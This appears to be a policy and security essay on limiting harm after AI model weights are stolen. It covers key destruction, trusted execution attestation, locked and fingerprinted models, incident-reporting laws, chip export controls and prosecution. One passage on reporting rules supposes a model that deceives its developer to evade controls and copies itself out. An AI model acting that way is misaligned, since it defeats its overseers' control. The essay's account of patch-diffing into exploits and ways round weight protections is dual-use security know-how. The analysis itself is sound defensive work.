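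AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues that society can't hold back dangerous capabilities forever and should use this time to prepare for them. For hacking, the lags above suggest a buffer of about half a year. A theft can remove that buffer for whoever gets the copy, or for everyone if the thief publishes the weights.

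Firefox is an encouraging example of what defenders can do with the time. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the browser in February 2026, more than all sources combined had reported to Mozilla in any month of 2025. Mozilla rated 14 of them as serious. It later gained access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months.

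Someone who stole Opus 4.6 in February and used it against an updated Firefox in May would have had far fewer flaws to find. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* goes further, arguing that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". It says that until recently the industry only tried to make attacks too expensive for most attackers, because eliminating attacks seemed unrealistic.

I'd want one more experiment before accepting this.

 

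A newer model may find more flaws than an older one and still miss some that the older one could find. Researchers could check by running Opus 4.6 on the version of Firefox that Mozilla had repaired with Mythos Preview's help and counting the flaws it still found. If the count were close to zero, releasing newer models would be a much better substitute for revocation, at least for software like Firefox.

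Fixes can also help attackers, because anyone who compares the new version of a program with the old one can see what changed and work out the flaw. This used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built working attacks from eight of them without help. It also built eight attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer.

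Less advanced models can do this too. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Each attack required only one click from the victim. A thief with an old model may therefore exploit a flaw that only a newer model could find, because the fix shows where to look. Until people install the update, the newer model's work has made their computers easier to attack.

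Firefox users mostly get updates automatically and quickly. Many other systems take months to update, and some, like the MSI computers with leaked Boot Guard keys, have weaknesses that no update can remove. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. They could both be right, since Delangue's argument fits a browser that one company can update for everyone, while the critic's fits an organisation with old equipment and a small security team.

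Software is also an unusually favourable case. If a stolen model could help someone make a dangerous virus, a better model might help design a vaccine, but testing the vaccine, manufacturing it and giving it to billions of people would take far longer than half a year.

### Does this encourage racing?

If developers count on better models to protect them after a theft, they have another reason to build more capable models as fast as possible. Many people already think developers are moving too fast. AP (2026) reported METR's findings about Anthropic's pace amid calls for a slowdown.

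Under the decay model, speeding up AI development appears to be a poor way to limit the damage from a theft. Suppose the whole industry doubles its pace to 28 points a year, and the thief still trails by seven months. The next theft is then worth 16.3 points instead of 8.2, and takes as long to lose its value. Models stolen earlier remain as capable as they were. Defenders still have seven months before others catch up, but they must prepare for twice as much new capability in that time.

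A developer could reply that slowing down unilaterally would be worse. If it stopped improving its models for seven months after a theft, the stolen copy would stay level with its best model throughout, and the thief's own models would catch up. This is a reasonable argument against a pause by one company, particularly if the thief is a rival that won't pause. It is a much weaker argument against a slowdown that the thief's side also joins.

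A developer can also help defenders without training a new model faster. Mozilla fixed hundreds of bugs with a model that Anthropic had already trained. After a theft, a developer could give more defenders access to its best existing model, even if that is the stolen one, and help them install the fixes. For a hospital that takes months to update its systems, this would probably be more useful than another model.

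## Can weights be made to depend on something that can be withdrawn?

Better models and software updates can limit what a thief achieves with a stolen copy, but they don't stop the copy from running. Before any theft, a developer could set up the model so that copies won't run without something the developer controls, such as a decryption key, a special processor or permission for each request. How much this helps depends on what the developer can still withhold after the file is stolen.

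### Destroying the key to a stolen file

A developer can encrypt every stored copy of the weights and keep the key elsewhere, for example in a hardware security module like DigiNotar's. Nobody can guess a modern 256-bit key, so a stolen copy of the encrypted file is useless as long as the key stays secret.

The thief can keep the encrypted file, though, and will have a working but old model if the key leaks three years later. The developer can remove this risk by key destruction, which means erasing every copy of the key so that nobody can ever decrypt the file. The developer must first decrypt a good copy of the weights and re-encrypt it with a new key, or it will lose the model too.

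Changing the key on the developer's own copy doesn't protect a stolen copy, because the old key still opens it. If a company rotates its keys every month but archives the old ones so that it can read old backups, a thief who has the encrypted file can still decrypt it by stealing the matching key from the archive.

The developer also has to act in time. Gianini, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *After Theft*, put the events in order:

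theft < detection ≤ response < key exposure

The paper concerns quantum data, for which physicists have devised encrypted copies that share a single-use key. Opening one copy uses up the key and makes the others permanently unreadable. Model weights are ordinary data, so the relevant part of the paper is its comparison with ordinary encryption, where the owner decrypts a trusted copy and then destroys the key. After detecting a suspected theft, the owner has to confirm it, get approval, decrypt the trusted copy and destroy the key, all before the key is exposed.

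Suppose an intruder copies the encrypted weights on 1 March, the developer notices on 10 March, and the intruder reaches the key on 15 March. The developer has five days to destroy the key. If it takes three days, the stolen file becomes useless, but if it takes a week, the intruder gets the model. If the intruder had reached the key on 8 March, the developer would have noticed the theft too late to prevent this.

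An ordinary key also doesn't disappear when someone uses it. The developer has to find and erase every copy, including those in backups and on the machines that load the model, and can't prove that none remains. Within these limits, destroying the key does revoke access to the encrypted weights. In one respect it is better than revoking a certificate, because no browser or server has to be notified. It doesn't stop a thief who copied the decrypted weights from a machine's memory.

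### Weights that stay inside the processor

A trusted execution environment protects the weights in memory as well. It is a protected part of a processor that decrypts and runs data which the machine's operator can't read. The weights arrive encrypted, and the developer releases the key only after a check called attestation:

1. The processor computes a hash of the software in its protected area and signs it with a key built into the chip.
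2. The developer's key server verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program.
3. If they match, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can read.

This gives the developer a relying party again. A thief who controls an ordinary computer can delete a licence check from the software, but here any change to the software changes the hash, and the key server then does not send the key. The approved program could also be written to stop unless it receives a new permission every day, which would let the developer shut down a copy that was already running. If Mistral had given its customers weights in this form, the employee who uploaded Miqu would probably have had only an encrypted file to upload.

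*AI Security Priorities*, the research agenda published in July 2026, describes wide support for this approach. OpenAI has called for extending it to AI processors, Anthropic has co-written a paper on it, and Google DeepMind's safety framework includes it for the riskiest models. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to use it for models that serve customers. The agenda, which ranked its priorities with help from more than 20 experts, placed this one fourth for importance but not among the ten most cost-effective.

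Chip makers still have no common format for attestation, so a developer that uses both AMD and Nvidia hardware must check each differently. Companies also need to manage keys for large numbers of machines and investigate break-ins without looking inside the protected area. Most current projects protect only finished models while they run. Training produces unfinished versions that can represent months of computing, and a thief who copies unencrypted weights at that stage avoids all the later protection.

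The agenda also warns that trusted execution environments weren't designed to survive a sustained attack by a highly capable adversary. Even the most advanced installations depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. An attacker needs to succeed only once, because decrypted weights, like a decrypted Blu-ray film, can be used without further permission. Withdrawing the keys afterwards protects only the copies still inside working hardware. This design may amount to revocation against a dishonest customer or an ordinary criminal, but it is safer to assume that it would only delay a state with time and money.

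Researchers have proposed a stronger device, the secure weight module, that would store the weights and do all the calculations inside a tamper-resistant case. It would accept only a narrow set of commands for submitting text and receiving answers, and would have no operating system or general-purpose instructions. The rest of the device couldn't copy the weights out of the memory that held them, and the module would erase its secrets if someone tried to open it. With fewer parts than an ordinary server, it might be simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that some of its protections work.

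Nobody has built such a module. Leading firms estimate that developing resistance to physical attack by a state will take 18 months to four years, and the complete module is several years from production, according to the agenda. The agenda also suggests keeping the loss of speed below 10%.

Even a perfect module would have to give answers, and a rival could train its own model on them (distillation). Cryptographers spent decades making sure that a security module's signatures don't reveal its key. AI has no comparable work, and a model's answers have to carry some of its knowledge to be useful. The agenda suggests adding a little noise to the answers and hiding the model's reasoning, but it treats copying a model through its answers as an open problem.

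Small devices need a different arrangement, because their protected areas can't hold a whole model. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) proposes leaving scrambled weights, mixed with decoys, on the unprotected graphics processor, while the protected area holds the small amount of data needed to unscramble the results. Someone who copied only the graphics processor's memory would get the scrambled weights and decoys. The design is for image-recognition networks and assumes the protected area is perfectly secure.

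### Models that need a key to work well

Encryption makes a whole file unreadable. A locked model is readable and runs on any suitable computer, but some or all of its abilities appear only with a secret key.

Early schemes for locking a model with a key were weak. *Preventing AI Misuse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews four from 2020 and 2021, all tested on small image-recognition models. In one, the key determined how to shuffle the pixels of each picture before it was fed to the model. One version classified 94.7% of pictures correctly with the right key and 25.8% with a wrong one. But further training on 2% of the original pictures raised a locked model's accuracy by 20 percentage points, and the owner could change the key only by retraining the model. A reader also pointed out that the key and the unlocked weights have to be in the memory of the user's computer at some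 point, where a thief may find both.

Later researchers taught language models to hide an ability unless a password appeared in the prompt. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) say that a small amount of fine-tuning restores the ability. They put the key in the arrangement of the weights instead.

Their "tiered language model" is one set of weights that works in two arrangements. In the public arrangement, it is an ordinary language model. The key is a list of swaps that exchange small groups of weights in one layer with groups in another. The swaps move about 5% of the weights. Afterward, the same weights form a model with extra abilities.

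Nobody can add such a key to a finished model, because random swaps ruin it. The researchers therefore train both arrangements from the start, in two stages:

1. Both arrangements learn from the same public text. The swappable 5% of the weights adjust only to improve the keyed arrangement, while the other 95% adjust to improve both. The public arrangement therefore learns to depend less on the swappable weights.
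2. The researchers freeze the 95% and train the swappable weights on private data, using the keyed arrangement. They minimise L + βR, where L is the keyed arrangement's error on the private data and R measures how far the public arrangement's predictions have drifted from what they were after the first stage. With β set at 0.1, the private material goes into the keyed arrangement and the public one stays almost the same.

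The extra computing is modest. Training the keyed arrangement on only one step in twenty adds about 5% to the computing needed for the first stage. In a separate comparison, the public arrangement needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same quality.

El Feghali and colleagues built models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. The larger one learned Spanish in its keyed arrangement, while its public arrangement didn't improve at Spanish or get worse at English. When they trained it to follow instructions, the keyed arrangement won more than 85% of comparisons on a standard test, against about 15% for the public one. The smaller model memorised 400 facts about invented people and recalled all of them with the key and none without it.

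They then tested whether a thief without the key could recover the invented facts. Fine-tuning the public arrangement on half the biographies taught it that half, but even after 100 passes through the data it got none of the others right, no better than a model that had never seen any of them. With an incomplete key, accuracy stayed near zero until the researchers applied more than 90% of the swaps.

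These are good results for hidden facts, but they may not carry over to skills. Knowing one invented person's salary doesn't help anyone guess another's, so the thief had no way to work out the missing half. But a thief who wanted a model that speaks Spanish could teach it Spanish. For a dangerous skill, the useful test would be whether a locked model relearns it faster than a model that never had it, but all the attacks in the paper used the biographies. The paper also contains no cryptographic proof, and a trillion-parameter model would be about 1,500 times the size of the largest model in it.

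The key is also small enough to copy in an instant. El Feghali and colleagues calculate that a model with 100 billion parameters would need a key of about 266 kilobytes. Anyone who has both the key and the weights has the full model permanently, and the developer can't issue a new key without training a new model. This kind of lock keeps the hidden abilities from someone who stole only the weights, but it doesn't withdraw anything from someone who also stole the key. Both thieves can use everything in the public arrangement.

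Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, use some of the weights themselves as the key. Their system, AdaLoc, removes the 5% of a network with the largest weights, keeps them in a trusted execution environment and leaves zeros in the main file. All later training changes only the 5%. Earlier locks tended to fail when the owner updated the model, because training spread the restored abilities into the unprotected weights. In three tests on new tasks, models with those locks still scored between 76% and 93% without a key. AdaLoc held up much better:

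| Pictures to classify | With the key | Without the key | Without the key, after fine-tuning on up to 20% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 10 types | 92.6% | 10.0% | 28.3% |
| Objects, 10 types | 91.3% | 10.0% | 26.6% |
| Objects, 100 types | 88.9% | 1.0% | 6.1% |

The third column shows what random guessing would score. The last column is less reassuring than it looks, because the fine-tuning in this test was probably weaker than what a competent thief would try. A fifth of the clothing pictures is 12,000 images, and even a simple program trained from scratch on that many would normally score far above 28%. Wang and colleagues tested only models that sort pictures or text into categories, and they expect that text-generating models may behave differently.

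With AdaLoc, customers who already have the main file need only the new 5% to get the latest version, and the same is true of a thief. Someone who stole the main file years ago could combine it with any key that leaked later. Wang and colleagues leave rotating and revoking keys after a compromise to future work. Until someone solves that, AdaLoc protects a stolen file much as encryption does. The owner must still keep the key from the thief, but has no assurance that the rest of the file is useless without it. At best, AdaLoc delays a thief who has the data and computing power to rebuild the missing part.

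### Asking permission for every input

A more ambitious design would let anyone download a model and run it privately, but only with the owner's permission for each input. In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) call such a model open-access, monetizable and loyal. The user sends the owner a hash of the input, which need not reveal the input itself. The owner combines the hash with a secret key to make a permission valid only for that input. The model answers normally with the permission and poorly without it.

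If this worked against a thief, it would be true revocation, because the owner could stop issuing permissions. But a thief could delete a separate check as easily as a licence check, so this one has to be so entangled with the model's calculations that removing it would destroy the model. Cheng and colleagues compare three ways to do this:

| Method | Extra computing | What the protection relies on |
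|---|---|---|
| Scrambling the program so that nobody can find the check | Almost none | The thief's failure to unscramble it |
| Running the check and the model in a trusted execution environment | Moderate | The chip and its manufacturer |
| Calculating on encrypted data | 1,000 to 100,000 times as much | Well-studied mathematics |

The last method, fully homomorphic encryption, keeps the weights, the question and the answer encrypted throughout the calculation. Someone who copied everything on the machine would still need the owner to decrypt each answer. But the method is far too slow. If it slowed the calculation by 1,000 to 100,000 times, a server that normally produced 38 tokens a second would take between 26 seconds and about 44 minutes for each token. The owner would also have to protect the unencrypted weights from which the encrypted version was made.

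Perfect protection is impossible in any case. Cheng and colleagues prove that someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited permissions can always reconstruct the model from its answers. They also estimate how many answers are enough. The number grows in proportion to

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where d measures the complexity of the kind of model, ε is the average error the copier will tolerate and δ is the chance that the attempt fails. Halving the tolerated error requires about four times as many answers. The formula doesn't give a usable number for a large language model, because nobody knows its constants well enough. But it does imply that an owner who wants to prevent copying has to limit how many permissions it issues, even to paying customers.

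### Fingerprints

Because none of these methods yet works for large models at a reasonable cost, Cheng and colleagues built a more modest system, OML 1.0. The owner fingerprints the model by training it to give particular responses to secret questions that an ordinary user would almost never ask. An owner who suspects that a public chatbot is running its model can ask a few of these questions and check for the expected responses.

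About 1,000 fingerprints fit into a model with 7 billion parameters without noticeably harming its other abilities. At least about half survived when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary data, as a company might to adapt it to its business. If half survive and the owner tries ten at random, the chance that all ten fail is about one in a thousand. The researchers didn't test deliberate attempts to erase the fingerprints, so the survival rate after a theft could be lower.

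OML 1.0 was designed for licensed companies that might under-report their use. A company deposits money, reports each use and loses the deposit if the owner catches it cheating. If it hides a fraction α of its use and the owner asks n secret questions, the chance of catching it is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. If a company hides 10% of its use, 50 questions would give the owner a 99.5% chance of catching it.

A thief has not signed a licence or paid a deposit, but the fingerprints can still help to show that a publicly offered model is a stolen copy. If each customer's copy had different fingerprints, they could also show whose copy had leaked. This only traces the copy, which keeps working while the owner gathers evidence. Tracing also requires access to the copy, which a government or criminal group running the model on its own machines would have no reason to give.

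## What can a developer or a government still do after a theft?

A developer can still revoke the intruder's access to its network, though it can't revoke the stolen copy of its weights. Governments can require the developer to report the theft, prosecute the thief, and make it harder to get enough processors to run the copy on a large scale.

### Shutting the intruder out

Someone who has copied the weights may still have working passwords, access keys and accounts, or a hidden program on the network that lets them back in. These all depend on the developer's servers, so the developer can cancel the credentials and rebuild the machines, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. This protects the next model but doesn't affect the stolen copy.

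The decay model described earlier gives a rough idea of what that protection is worth. A thief who is seven months behind gains 8.2 points from one theft, and that gain shrinks to nothing over those seven months. The total is about 2.4 point-years, where one point-year is a one-point gain that lasts a year. If the intruder stays on the network for a year and copies each new model, the gain remains at 8.2 points all year and then starts to shrink, for a total of 10.6 point-years. Shutting the intruder out on the first day would prevent more than three-quarters of that total.

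The developer also needs to know how the intruder got in. Otherwise it can't be sure that its new credentials are safe, a problem Microsoft had after Storm-0558. Without knowing that, it might also have to keep its next model off the old machines until it has rebuilt them all.

As well as the weights, an intruder may have taken the techniques and know-how that developers use to improve their models, which are the subject of *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. An employee can give away a method in a conversation, and stolen weights may reveal some of the methods used to make them. Changing passwords doesn't take this knowledge back from a thief, so a developer has to limit what each employee and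 account can see before a break-in.

RAND has published much more about preventing thefts than about responding to them. Its 2024 report on weights sets out five levels of protection. A newer report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues does the same for know-how and lists 44 ways to steal it, but has no chapter on responding to a successful theft. The leading developers' safety frameworks also seem to deal mainly with prevention. Developers may have private response plans, and they have good reason not to publish details that would help a thief. But the software companies and hospitals that would have to act on a warning can't prepare for plans they haven't seen.

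### The duty to report

Three sets of rules deal specifically with incidents at developers of the most advanced models:

| Rules | When a theft of weights counts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | When it is a "serious cybersecurity breach" | 5 days | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | When it "results in death or bodily injury" | 15 days from discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
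| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | When it "results in death or bodily injury" | 72 hours from when the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that it has happened | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

The five-day deadline comes from a law firm's summary, BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code itself, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), treats the removal of a model's weights as an example of a serious breach, whether or not anyone gets hurt, so a theft with no visible harm should count.

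The code is voluntary, though. The EU's AI Act requires every developer of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, and regulators will assume that those who follow the code are complying, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Act defines a serious incident by a list of harms, such as deaths and damage to property, so a developer that hasn't signed the code could argue that a theft with no visible harm isn't a serious incident.

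The two American laws have almost identical definitions. Both cover "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only if someone dies or is injured as a result. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California law as enacted, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the New York wording. Legislators added California's injury condition in an amendment, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

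Suppose a foreign government copies an unreleased model in March and uses it for espionage, and the developer finds out in April. Nobody has been hurt, so neither state's law requires a report.

Both laws also set a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the deadline applies only to a "critical safety incident", and a theft doesn't become one until it has injured someone. A developer could therefore know that a thief was about to use its model in an attack and have no duty under this provision to warn anyone.

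Some thefts could be reportable in other ways. A developer must report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. But for cyberattacks, the model must have acted without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang closely supervised a stolen model during a billion-dollar attack, the incident might not meet the definition. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a model deceived its developer and copied itself out, the incident could therefore be reportable at once, unlike a person's theft of the same file.

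Other laws may still require disclosure. Companies listed on US stock exchanges, for example, generally have four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding it is material. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer whose weights had been stolen would take a legal risk by continuing to describe them as secure.

The fines are small for companies this large. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts New York's maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and California's at $1 million per violation.

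Reporting a theft lets officials investigate and warn others, but it doesn't directly limit the thief. Both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws, so someone still has to decide to tell the people the thief might attack.

### Warning the likely targets

Unlike most victims of theft, the developer still has what was stolen. It can use the model to find flaws in widely used software and report them to the software's makers. It could start with the systems that take longest to repair, since defenders may have already lost their usual head start. If the model could help someone make a dangerous virus, the developer could also warn companies that make DNA to order, so that they can check orders more strictly.

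Officials need to know what an unreleased model can do before they can judge how serious its theft is. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, argues that the US government should learn about these models in advance. It also recommends that intelligence agencies tell developers about attempts to hack them and that the industry set up a centre for sharing threat information. The article is mainly about preventing theft, but a developer could use the same channels to warn others after one.

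A public warning also tells the thief that the developer has noticed. The thief may then use the model sooner, or hurry to find the key if the stolen file is encrypted. A developer would probably do better to cut off the intruder and destroy that key first, then contact the most exposed organisations privately. It should have those contacts ready, because recipients have mistaken real warnings from both Microsoft and DigiCert for spam or phishing.

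Each security flaw that defenders fix leaves fewer systems that someone could attack with the stolen model. If defenders fixed enough flaws quickly, stealing a model to use for hacking would also become less attractive, though this wouldn't deter a company that wanted the model for research.

### Denying computing power

The thief needs processors to run the stolen model, so restricting access to processors is the closest anyone else can come to limiting its use. If the thief rents processors, the cloud company can close the account, but the thief can move the weights to another provider. A government can also restrict who gets processors.

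The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. In 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency responsible for export controls, concluded that providing computing power over the internet wasn't an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

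A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The rule also covers Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

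"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives about 15,800 units. A data centre can therefore provide 757 H200s to Chinese companies without passing the threshold.

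This can be compared with the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, which fits on one server with eight H200s:

| Task | H200s needed | Compared with the 757 allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Run one copy of the stolen model | 8 | About 1% |
| Run 94 copies | 752 | Just under the limit |
| Train a new model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | About 32,500 | 43 times the limit |

The training estimate assumes that the chips achieve 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. Training with 8-bit numbers might halve the number of chips needed, but that number would still be more than 20 times the limit. With only 757 chips and 16-bit numbers, training would take more than ten years. The leading developers need far more chips than this table suggests. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that some clusters now have over 100,000 AI chips.

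If each server can handle 30 conversations at once, 94 servers can handle about 2,800, which is too few for a popular chatbot but plenty for an intelligence agency or a research team. The rule would therefore seriously obstruct a Chinese company that wanted to train a leading model abroad. It would somewhat limit how many people the company could serve with a stolen model, but would hardly affect private use of one.

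The limit is also easier to avoid when running a model than when training one. It applies to one data centre or a group of "linked" ones, which share their work and data as a single system. Chips training a model together have to exchange data constantly, but separate copies of a finished model don't need to communicate. A company could run 94 copies at each of several unconnected sites, unless BIS decided the sites were linked.

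Chinese companies have other sources of chips too. Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to export H200s and similar chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Chinese companies can also lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research company SemiAnalysis.

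SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips, enough to run roughly 100,000 copies of the example model. The public evidence is indirect. China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China, mainly because many servers travel through other countries. These figures also include unrestricted servers. SemiAnalysis also relies on private data that outsiders can't check. Even if its estimate is several times too high, China has more than enough chips to run a stolen model privately.

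Chip scarcity still has some effect, because chips running a stolen model aren't available to train a new one. A thief with few chips also has to work more slowly or attack fewer targets at once. But the rule wasn't designed for stolen models, and it doesn't cover a criminal gang that is based in a country without an arms embargo and rents a single server. The rule also formally abolished a separate export category for model weights, which BIS had said in May 2025 it wouldn't enforce. Thieves would ignore a licence requirement, so abolishing the category probably makes little difference here.

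### Prosecuting the thief

In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets. They accused Ding of copying confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that runs its data centres, and the case didn't involve model weights. A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026.

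The copying began in 2022, almost two years before the charges. A thief with a model's weights could make any number of copies in that time, and a conviction wouldn't delete them. Police can recover stolen weights only if they seize every copy, which is most likely when they catch an employee before the file has gone anywhere else.

Prosecution mainly reduces the incentive to steal. In Nevo's example of 50 employees with access to the weights, if fear of prison cut each employee's chance of leaking them from 2% to 1%, the chance that nobody leaks them would rise from 36% to about 61%. The threat of prison is much weaker against hackers who work for a foreign government and never travel to a country that would arrest them.

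Courts can also limit how many people use a stolen model. A company that openly sold access to one would risk lawsuits and the seizure of its servers, and its business customers might not want to be involved. LLaMA spread despite Meta's takedown requests, partly because the people sharing it over BitTorrent were hard to find. A large company with offices and bank accounts in the United States would be easy to find and have much more to lose.
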